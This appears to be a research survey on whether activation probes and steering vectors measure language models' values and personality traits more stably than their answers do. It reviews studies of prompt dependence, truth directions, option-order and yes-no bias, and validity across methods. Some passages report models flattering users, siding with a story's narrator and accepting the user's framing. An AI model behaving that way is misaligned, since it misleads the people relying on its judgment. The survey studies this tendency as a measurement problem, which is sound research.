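Two prompts written to elicit the same trait can also bring out different versions of it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used three methods to extract directions for "evil" from OLMo-3-7B, a text-completion model. One method's prompt described a malicious or kindly character called Alex and began a sentence about him, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". The other two used short dialogues and stories. A judge model kept only the coherent continuations that showed the intended character.

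The three directions had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but they were still far more similar than two random directions, which usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Steering with the directions from descriptions, dialogues and stories raised the model's evil score by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the unsteered model scored about 2. The directions also worked across formats, with a significant effect in eight of the nine combinations of extraction method and test format.

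In OLMo, texts steered with the direction from descriptions contained more attacks by characters who felt insulted, while texts steered with the direction from dialogues contained more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. In Apertus-8B, the second model in the study, the dialogue direction produced more sadism. Each method therefore seems to select some aspects of a broad trait, but not the same aspects in every model. The same could happen with a value such as security, which covers both personal safety and social order.

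Random error probably accounts for some of the gap between the directions. The description method yielded usable pairs of texts 72% of the time, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues, so the averages for stories and dialogues are based on less data. But the error would have to be large to explain the whole gap. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the one that unlimited data would give, and the errors were unrelated, the measured cosine between two directions would be about 0.81 times the true one. A measured value of 0.45 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.56.

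Changing the source of the labels had much less effect. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new directions had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones for all four traits. But both judges used the same definition of each trait, so the test would not reveal a mistake they shared.

### Similar averages, different cases

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made a broader comparison on an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. One set tested short-sightedness by offering $10 now or $100 after a week. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which combined three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer letter already filled in.

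For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of this variation comes from the token at which Braun recorded activations. This was the answer letter when the answer was filled in, and otherwise the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. The model's computation differs between those two points. But token position doesn't explain all the variation, because similarities also ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 among prompts with the answer filled in, and from 0.32 to 0.44 among those without it.

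Despite these differences, all seven prompt types were about equally effective on average, and none was consistently best. They also tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Across the 36 sets, the effects of many pairs of prompt types correlated at more than 0.8. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. Vectors from the five-example prompts even correlated negatively with many of the others, so they tended to work better on questions where those others worked worse. For every prompt type, steering moved between 29% and 43% of answers in the wrong direction.

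A simple approximation shows how vectors can agree on averages and disagree on cases. For a small push of size c along vector v, the change in the log-odds of the answer to question i is roughly

$$\Delta_i \approx c\,(g_i \cdot v)$$

where g_i lists how much the log-odds respond to each activation. Averaged over many questions, the effect depends only on how far v points along the average of the g_i. Two vectors can match in that respect and differ in every other, and the differences will help on some questions and hurt on others. Similar steering success is therefore weak evidence that two directions would give the same measurements. Braun also argues that low reliability is a sign that the behaviour has no single direction in the model, in which case better prompts would not solve the problem.

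### Truth directions

Researchers have studied prompt dependence most closely in directions for truth. They train a probe to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, and test it on other kinds of statement. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

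Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for plain statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", those from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0. They had learned a mixture of truth and sentence form, which tests on plain statements alone would not have revealed. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that works for both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that.

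Instructions changed the results as well. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. The request adds no information about the statement's subject, but it significantly changed the directions and how well they transferred to other tasks. It could even improve transfer to tasks that involve recalling facts. Schouten and colleagues (2025), whom Poulis and colleagues cite, found that putting a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies it as true.

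Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or". Probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the direction was not an artifact of training the probes.

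The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which even a nearly useless probe can achieve. They also tested each model at a single layer. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues describe as a point of transition between the two directions, so one would expect a probe there to succeed on some topics and fail on others. The choice of layer could also explain part of the apparent advantage of larger models. Probes also seem to generalise better when trained on more varied material. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets, and Gilg and colleagues found it for preference probes trained on several personas.

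These findings may not fully apply to values, because there is no answer key for checking which of two disagreeing probes is right. An instruction or persona may also change what a model favours, whereas asking a model to judge a statement doesn't change whether the statement is true. If a researcher finds a different direction under a new persona, that result could therefore be accurate.

Another reason values could be harder to measure than truth is that a truth probe only has to separate two groups, which it can still do after changes that would scramble a ranking of a thousand tasks. However, some truth probes fail because the model must first work something out. For example, truth directions for arithmetic appear only in later layers. A model's preference against writing spam may not require a comparable calculation.

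### When two different vectors give the same scores

A measure can be stable even if different prompts produce directions with a low cosine similarity. If two features of the training items nearly always occur together, a direction that detects one will rank the items in the same order as a direction that detects the other.

In an invented example, a model's activations have two dimensions, the harmlessness of a task and the politeness of the request. Direction A is (1, 0.1) and mostly measures harmlessness. Direction B is (0, 1) and measures only politeness. Their cosine is 0.10, so they are almost at right angles. The researcher used the first four tasks in the table to find the directions.

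| Task | Harmlessness | Politeness | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | −3 | −2 | −3.2 | −2 |
| Write a fake review | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |
| Plan a holiday | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Write to a bereaved friend | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| *New:* phishing email, requested politely | −3 | 2 | −2.8 | 2 |
| *New:* letter to a friend, requested rudely | 3 | −2 | 2.8 | −2 |

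On the original tasks, the two directions give the same ranking and their scores correlate at 0.99, so a researcher could not use those data to choose between them. In the last two rows, only the tone of the request changes. Direction A still ranks the letter well above the phishing email, but direction B now ranks the phishing email above the letter. A researcher who had found direction B would report that the model's preferences reverse with the wording, although only the probe's ranking had changed.

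The general relationship depends on how the features vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over a set of items, the correlation between the scores from two directions is

$$r = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{(w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A)(w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B)}}$$

This correlation equals the cosine only when the features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. In the example, it is 0.99 while the cosine is 0.10, because the features are strongly correlated.

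Two almost identical directions can also give many items different scores. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98. But if the two features are uncorrelated and the second has ten times the standard deviation of the first, the correlation between the two directions' scores is only 0.45, because the second feature accounts for most of the variance in the second direction's scores despite its small weight.

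Gilg and colleagues' experiments include a real case similar to the table. The probes they trained after removing the preference vector were at right angles to it, but performed clearly worse only on unfamiliar topics.

For measurement, the useful comparison is therefore between the directions' scores on the same items. A researcher would find one direction from each set of prompts, use both to score the same activations from items in neither set, and correlate the two rankings. Some items should separate features that usually occur together, as polite requests for harmful tasks do, because agreement on ordinary items may only reflect correlations in the training data.

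The researcher also needs a benchmark for this result, and can get one by splitting one set of prompts in half and finding a direction from each half. If the two halves' rankings correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.93 between different prompt types would mean that the choice of prompts hardly matters, regardless of the cosine between the directions, while a correlation of 0.5 would mean that it matters a great deal. The truth studies come close to this test when they apply a probe from one kind of statement to another. The studies of values and traits rely mainly on cosines and steering, so their low cosines do not show whether the directions would rank a model's preferences differently.

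## Are activation readings steadier than answers to the same questions?

A brief search found no study that varies the wording and option order of value questions and reports how much both a model's answers and a probe's scores change. The closest comparison is about personality traits. Its results favour activations, but it doesn't use the same test for both kinds of measure.

### A common scale for ratings and probe scores

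A rating might run from 1 to 7, while probe scores have no natural unit, because doubling the length of the probe's vector doubles every score. A one-point drop in a rating therefore can't be compared directly with a drop in a probe score. But a researcher can calculate what share of each measure's variance comes from the items and what share comes from the format. Multiplying all of a measure's scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change these shares.

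If every item appears once in every format, the total variance splits exactly into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{shift}} + V_{\text{mix}}$$

V_item is the variance of the items' averages. V_shift is the variance of the formats' averages, which is large when a format raises or lowers all the scores together. V_mix is the remaining variance, which is large when a format affects some items more than others. Only V_mix can change the ranking. In the invented example below, each rating is an average over many samples, so sampling noise can be ignored.

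| Policy | Rating, format 1 | Rating, format 2 | Probe, format 1 | Probe, format 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals | 6 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Voting at 16 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| A higher fuel tax | 3 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| A ban on private cars | 2 | 2 | −20 | 0 |

| Measure | Items | Uniform shift | Mix | Items, after removing the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 81% | 3% | 16% | 83% |
| Probe scores | 77% | 23% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

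On the raw share, the ratings look slightly steadier. But the second format raised every probe score by about 20 points without changing the ranking, while voting at 16 and the fuel tax swapped places in the ratings. The probe is much better for ranking policies within one format. It would be a poor measure for a researcher who treats any score below 0 as opposition, because the car ban scores below 0 in only one of the formats.

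Activation readings and answers need to be tested on the same items, because a more varied set raises the share of variance that items explain. The share also depends on what is being compared. *EconEvals* (2025) tests how patient six models are in economic decisions. It reports that differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variance in scores, while changing a person's name in the prompt explained 0.31%. Those figures compare whole models under a very mild change of format, so they give little idea of how much one model's ranking of items would change if the prompt were paraphrased.

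### Personality scores from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each trait, the model answered questions under a prompt to show the trait, a prompt to avoid it and a neutral prompt. Ma and colleagues averaged the activations for each prompt and calculated how far the neutral average lay along the line from "avoid" to "show":

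$$c = \frac{v_n \cdot v_p}{v_p \cdot v_p}, \qquad \text{score} = s_{\text{avoid}} + c\,(s_{\text{show}} - s_{\text{avoid}})$$

The vector v_p runs from the "avoid" average to the "show" average, v_n runs from the "avoid" average to the neutral one, and the two s values are GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the replies, out of 100. If the replies scored 5 and 95 and c were 0.35, the trait score would be 36.5.

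The researchers repeated this with ten sets of prompts and did the same for two questionnaires and for free replies scored by the judge model. The activation method had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, it was 2.5 points, compared with 12.8 on a 120-item questionnaire and 15.3 for the free replies.

On the common scale, with the five traits treated as items, the published means and standard deviations for Qwen imply that traits account for about 66% of the variance on a 50-item questionnaire, 85% on the 120-item one, 92% in judged free replies and 99.7% with the activation method. Most of the gap between the last two comes from extraversion. Without it, judged free replies reach 99.4%.

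The comparison with the questionnaires is uneven because Ma and colleagues used different kinds of rewrites for each method. They reworded the questionnaire items, sometimes changing their meaning. One rewrite of "I have a vivid imagination" was "I tend to daydream and mentally explore possibilities". For the activation method, they used different questions about the same trait, or rewrote the instructions to show or avoid it. They didn't vary the order of the answers.

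The activation method also depends on judged replies for both ends of its scale, so it isn't purely an internal measure. Its readings were steady, but the trait levels could still differ from those in judged free replies. For neuroticism, Llama 3 8B scored 32 with the activation method and 12 in judged free replies.

### Measures that cannot move

Some measures stay constant because the change of format does not apply to them. Gilg and colleagues' probe, for example, scores one task at a time, so there is no first or second option for position bias to favour. The same is true when a model is asked to rate one task at a time. Comparing a single-task probe with a model's choices between two tasks therefore changes two things at once, whether the measure uses activations or answers and whether each task is judged alone or against another.

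A fair comparison gives both measures a chance to move, which means reading the probe at a token that the change of format can affect:

| Change of format | Where to read the probe | Answer to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of an item | End of the item's text | Rating of that item alone |
| Reversed rating scale | Last token before the answer | Rating of that item alone |
| Reversed order of two options | End of each option, or last token before the answer | Choice between the two |

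### Ratings, choices, free answers and hidden states from the same runs

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest study to record both answers and activations on value questions. It used 5,144 situations from four collections: 3,000 dilemmas about AI policy and deployment, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Each social situation came with five prepared responses, and the rest had two.

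The study covered 35 configurations (models with fixed settings), of which 20 were instruction-tuned and 15 were text-completion models. Each configuration rated every prepared response separately, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It also chose between responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options. In a later round, it chose between its own answer and the prepared responses.

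Only 17 configurations gave enough valid ratings and choices to compare. Most of the others were text-completion models that didn't answer in the required form. All 17 tended to later choose the response they had rated higher, in each of the four collections. Ten also passed the checks that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across collections. Among these ten, choices matched ratings a median of 73% of the time (range 67% to 86%), counting tied ratings as half a match.

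Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned towards option A and eight towards B, so the median signed effect was only 2 percentage points. Ignoring direction, the median lean was about 7.5 points, but even that understates how often order decided the outcome. When a model sees every pair in both orders, it can choose A more than half the time only if it picks A both times on some pairs. Ministral 8B chose A about 66% of the time, so it picked A both times on at least 31% of pairs.

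Models also usually chose their own earlier answers over prepared ones. Scores ran from −1 (always the prepared answer) to +1 (always the model's own), and a choice counted as 0 if it changed with the order of the options. The median across the 17 configurations that qualified was 0.79. This may reflect a lasting value, but models may also have chosen their own answers for their style, or because they fit the situation better than the prepared ones.

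The value profiles agreed less well. Chetvergov and colleagues used scoring models to turn each configuration's ratings, choices and free answers into a ranking of the ten Schwartz values. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but 0.43 between ratings and free answers and 0.50 between choices and free answers. Ratings and choices were more likely to agree because both profiles came from the same prepared responses. The main scoring model detected no value in almost half of the free answers, and no configuration met the coverage requirement for claiming a shared profile.

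The researchers compressed each hidden-state (activation) vector to 256 numbers and trained linear probes to predict the model's answers. They trained on about 60% of situations, used 20% to choose the layer and tested on the rest. The table gives medians for instruction-tuned models in the prediction columns and for every configuration with enough data in the transfer columns. Transfer means training on one collection and testing on another, and the figures are gains over a baseline with shuffled labels.

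| What the probe predicts | End of prompt | After the answer | Transfer, end of prompt | Transfer, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (rank correlation) | 0.81 | 0.87 | +0.67 | +0.77 |
| Choice (accuracy, chance 0.50) | 0.73 | 0.77 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Values in the free answer (rank correlation) | 0.25 | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.26 |
| Own or prepared answer (accuracy, chance 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.64 | – | – |

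The result for ratings is good evidence that, before a model answers, its activations carry information about what it will endorse, in a form shared across different kinds of situation. For choices, Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models represent conflicts in a way that is more specific to each collection. That alone doesn't explain why all 22 configurations fell below the baseline, because a probe that had learned nothing transferable should have scored close to it. Either the direction that indicates a choice in one collection tends to indicate the wrong choice in another, or the baseline is higher than chance.

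None of this establishes whether activations are steadier than answers. The tests measure how well a probe predicts an answer, not how much its score changes when the format changes. Chetvergov and colleagues stored hidden states for both orders of every pair, so they could compare how much reversing the options changes the scores and the choices, without rerunning the models. Their data don't allow the same comparison for paraphrases.

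### Reading an answer back

Probes predicted ratings better after the answer than at the end of the prompt in nearly every case, but this is weak evidence about preferences. Once a model has written "very much like me", those words become part of its input, and a probe can predict the rating by recognising them. The layers the researchers selected support this explanation. The best layer for predicting ratings was typically near the top of the network at the end of the prompt, but after the answer it was typically the first, where the activations still contain little beyond the words themselves.

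A reading taken after the answer is as unstable as the answer. If reversing the options changes "A" to "B", the probe's score changes too, whether or not the preference did. Reading at the end of the prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model computes the first token of its answer there.

Asking a model about its state can also change the activation reading. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four emotional states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Across 100 conversations, they interrupted after each reply to ask the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They compared the probe's score at the start of that answer with its score at the start of the reply to the user's real next message.

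The rating question shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations and substantially changed their order. Scores at the start of successive ordinary replies correlated at 0.50, but scores after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with those in the next ordinary reply. Where the ratings were significantly and positively related to the scores, probe scores taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings, while those taken before it explained only 2.0%.

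Asking changes the internal score, so the score seems to inherit instability from the question. But much of the change may come from the switch to giving a number, because a question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores just as far. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that the later reading may partly represent the rating itself. The probes measured emotional states, and asking may disturb readings of values less.

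### Statements and their opposites

A probe should also respond when the content is reversed. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) tested this using a method called PA-CCS. The 16 models tested had 110 million to 9 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

It builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. The researcher adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and records the activations. Training rewards the probe for giving the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, and for not leaving both near 0.5. The score for a statement S combines them:

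$$p(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(S,\text{yes}) + 1 - p(S,\text{no})\right]$$

Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as one saying that women are effective leaders in many fields and another saying that they are too emotional to lead. One dataset had 622 pairs, some reworded and some formed by negation. Another had 625 pairs that differed only by "not". A control version replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

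They used three measures. Separation accuracy is the share of statements that the probe sorts correctly into safe and harmful. Polar consistency compares agreeing with the safe statement S with rejecting the harmful statement H, and the reverse:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p(S,\text{yes})-p(H,\text{no}))^2 + (p(S,\text{no})-p(H,\text{yes}))^2\right]$$

The sign is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements, and values near 0 are best. The contradiction index is high when the probe gives S and H similar answers:

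$$\mathrm{CI} = p(S,\text{yes})\,p(H,\text{yes}) + p(S,\text{no})\,p(H,\text{no})$$

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers reached 75% separation accuracy on the two main datasets, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Switching between those datasets changed the larger models' polar consistency by 0.03 on average and their contradiction index by 0.07. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32, so the probes were responding to negation and not merely to an extra word. Instruction-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

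The consistency is weaker than these results suggest. A probe that gave every version a probability of 0.5 would have a perfect polar consistency of 0 and a contradiction index of 0.5. Among layers in the larger models with at least 75% accuracy, the median index was 0.41, not far below 0.5. A perfectly consistent probe would have the same index if it gave the safe statement a probability of only about 0.71. The main comparisons also left out layers with low accuracy, and so excluded many of the places where the probe failed.

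Sadiekh and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a model's answers to the same pairs might have been more consistent than its probe's scores. Part of the probe's consistency comes from its design, because training rewards opposite scores for "Yes" and "No" and the final score averages over both. Researchers can average a model's answers the same way.

### Averaging and correcting the answers

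A single answer in a single format is too easy a rival for a probe. A researcher with access to activations can also ask the question several times in different formats and average the results. If s is the item share for one format, with any uniform shift removed, and each format disturbs the items in its own unrelated way, then the average over k formats has a share of

$$s_k = \frac{k\,s}{1+(k-1)\,s}$$

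The ratings in the example above have a share of 83%. Averaging over five such formats would raise it to 96%, and over ten to 98%. A probe with a share of 95% would therefore be steadier than one rating but less steady than the average of five. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a behavioural measure of this kind, which combines answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question.

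How much answers change when a prompt is reworded also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewriting the prompt changed scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire by 9.3% of their average, but changed scores from decisions in concrete scenarios by 2.5%. A probe that gives steadier results than a questionnaire may therefore not be steadier than a set of decisions.

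Averaging across formats does not remove a bias they all share, so removing it requires formats in which the bias pushes in opposite directions. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used this approach with 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offered a choice between an action with better overall consequences and one that followed a moral rule.

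If a model says "no" when asked whether it approves of an action, it might disapprove, favour the word "no", or favour the option in that position. Asking whether it opposes the action helps to separate these, because "no" now supports the action. Let p₊ be the probability of supporting the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability when "no" means support. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

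where z estimates the model's stance and b the pull of the answer, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9. The first question alone suggests clear disapproval and the second clear approval. Together they give a stance of +0.2, mild support, and a pull of −0.6 towards "no".

Asking both questions again with "no" printed first separates b into an effect of the word and an effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position.

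Another test replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. It revealed a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, regardless of the answer's wording or position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a total pull of −0.08 in yes-no questions, but a pull of +0.42 towards affirming. An opposite pull towards the word "no" may have offset this. Comparing answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions would have made the model look almost unbiased.

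Three measures of the models' stance largely agreed. The models' free-text decisions, as classified by a second model, had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings averaged over 24 formats and also with the corrected yes-no stance. For a single rating format, differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance, depending on the configuration. If the formats' effects were unrelated, averaging over 24 formats would raise even the lowest share to about 99%.

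That is a demanding standard for any probe. But the dilemmas differed widely in how strongly the models favoured one course, which raises the share. Their text also never changed, so the result doesn't cover paraphrases. Outside researchers can't read these models' activations, so a direct comparison would have to use open models.

### The missing experiment

*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) tests, for facts and mathematics, whether internal representations stay stable when the wording, format, context or language changes but the correct answer doesn't. Its design is close to what a study of values would need, but its stability measures leave out the model's generated answers, and a study of values would have to record those as well as the internal representations.

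A test could use 200 policies, each worded in six human-checked paraphrases. Each paraphrase would appear with the rating scale in both directions and with two sets of labels, making 24 prompts per policy and 4,800 in all. The model should be close to neutral on at least half the policies, because format affects those answers most. In Haonan Huang's study, Gemini 3 Flash had almost no average bias in one comparison because only three dilemmas were close calls for it.

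The researchers would calculate each rating from the probabilities of all the options, which removes sampling noise. They would train the probe on other policies, with ratings averaged over formats that don't appear in the test, so that it doesn't learn the bias of one format. They would run the same test on two alternative measures, an average of ratings over several formats and a probe trained on a separate text encoder. They would also include reversed policies, such as keeping the voting age at 18, to check that each measure responds to content.

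The item shares would show which measure is steadier. To find out why, the researchers would also take the change in each policy's rating between formats, subtract the average change across all policies, and do the same for probe scores. They would then correlate the two sets of results.

| Explanation | Item share of probe scores, without the uniform shift | Do scores and ratings move together on the same policy? |
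|---|---|---|
| Readout distortion | Close to 100% | No |
| Inherited instability | Similar to the share for ratings | Yes |
| Some of each | In between | Partly |
| The probe itself detects wording | Below 100% | No |

The invented scores at the start of this section are consistent with readout distortion, because the rating for voting at 16 fell by two points while its probe score rose about as much as every other policy's.

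For paraphrases, the probe should read activations at the end of the policy's text, before the rating scale appears. By the last token of the prompt, the model is already computing its answer, so probe scores could follow the ratings under either hypothesis. A fixed instruction before the policy, saying that the model will have to judge what follows, would make the model more likely to evaluate the policy by the end of its text. The effect of the scale's direction is harder to test because only activations after the scale can reflect it. If scores there stayed stable while the ratings changed, that would support readout distortion, but scores that moved with the ratings would be consistent with both explanations.

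## What would consistency across wordings and formats establish?

Suppose a researcher tested 200 policies and found that a probe's scores barely changed between 24 versions of each prompt. The probe would be reliable, because it gives nearly the same score each time it measures the same policy. It might not be valid, because the score could reflect something other than what the model favours. A survey whose answers never change could also be reliable without being valid.

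### Stability without information

Shen and colleagues imagine a scorer that gives every option equal probability on every question, which would make it perfectly stable across formats. Variance shares can detect this flaw, since there is no variance for items to explain when every item gets the same score. A scorer that ranks policies by how many people they affect would pass that check, because items would account for 100% of the variance in its scores, but its ranking would contain no information about the model's preferences.

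A useful measure must therefore also change when it should. When Shen and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the scoring methods that responded most were not necessarily the ones most affected by relabeling or reordering the options, so a measure can be responsive without being unstable.

### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether training that made a model's moral verdicts steadier also improved its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be fulfilled. For each dilemma, Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed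 with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded the winning arguments.

The researchers tested the model before and after training on three existing benchmarks.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (680 ambiguous moral choices) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side of the conflict tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
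| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Each version of the model judged its own replies for framing, so the 5.2% and 7.5% come from different judges. A larger model that judged both sets of replies also found an increase of 4.3 points, but it flagged a very different number of replies than the versions themselves did, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. The researchers trained the model only once with this method, though two variants of the training also produced fewer reversals without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator.

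Greater decisiveness could explain the drop in reversals. In the log-odds model of position bias described earlier, the order of the options determines which answer is more likely whenever the bias b is larger than the preference v. If b is 1 and training raises v from 0.5 to 1.5, the more likely answer no longer changes with the order, even though b is still 1. The trained model did become more decisive in its advice, with indirect replies falling from 25.5% to 6.2%.

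Showing the original model four arbitrary examples, without any training, reduced reversals to 4.3%, but the model still sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. The trained model's consistency also did not carry over to another task. When it compared arguments written by people, its verdict changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use "validity" to mean the soundness of a model's moral judgments, not the validity of a measure. A model that always sides with the narrator may have poor judgment, yet its answers may still reveal a stable tendency to please. Their results matter for measuring values because they show that stability under one change of format is weak evidence of stability under another. A researcher who only reversed the options would have recorded a large improvement and missed that the verdict still often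 depended on who told the story.

### Agreement between different methods

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. Each test score reflects both the trait and the method, so two tests can agree merely because they share a method. In one study of schoolchildren they discuss, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

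Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. In an invented example, a researcher gives one model 100 personas and uses both a survey and a probe to measure how strongly each persona favours security and benevolence. Each number in the table is a correlation across the personas. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which are correlations between two sets of wordings for the same measure.

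| | Survey: security | Survey: benevolence | Probe: security | Probe: benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: security | (0.80) | | | |
| Survey: benevolence | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
| Probe: security | 0.45 | 0.12 | (0.95) | |
| Probe: benevolence | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.60 | (0.95) |

Survey and probe scores for the same value correlate moderately, at 0.45 for security and 0.48 for benevolence. Correlations between different values measured by different methods are much lower, at 0.12 and 0.15, so both methods measure something specific to each value.

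Campbell and Fiske also expect two measures of the same value to correlate more strongly than measures of two different values taken with the same method. The survey and probe correlate at 0.45 and 0.48 on the two values. The survey narrowly passes this test, because its scores for security and benevolence correlate at 0.40. The probe fails, because its scores for the two values correlate at 0.60. The two probe directions may share a component unrelated to either value, such as the tendency to follow instructions that Han and colleagues found in their prompted value vectors. The probe's reliability of 0.95 does not reveal this problem. With more than two values, the researcher could also check whether the values correlate in the same pattern under both methods.

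The comparison with different values matters because two methods can agree even if neither can tell one model's values from another's. In *STONIC*, for instance, a model's ratings and choices gave fairly similar rankings of ten values. That could happen if most models put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A stricter test would check whether a model's ratings match its own choices better than they match another model's choices.

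Whether a response tendency counts as a value or a method effect depends on the purpose of the test, as Campbell and Fiske acknowledge. A model's tendency to agree with the user is a nuisance in a study of its views on euthanasia, but it is the object of a study of deference. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent revision of their framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the problems that still limit the statistical approaches that followed the original.

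### Does having a value require consistency?

Inconsistency might prove that a model lacks a value, even if consistency doesn't prove that it has one. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) assume that consistency is necessary for having a value. Using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, they compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages.

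Moore and colleagues' inconsistency score runs from 0 to about 0.46 for questions with two answers. On related questions about controversial US topics, 84 people averaged 0.29. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 on US topics, and its text-completion version averaged 0.12. They conclude that large models are about as consistent as people, or more so. If having values required perfect consistency, most of the human participants would have no values on these topics either.

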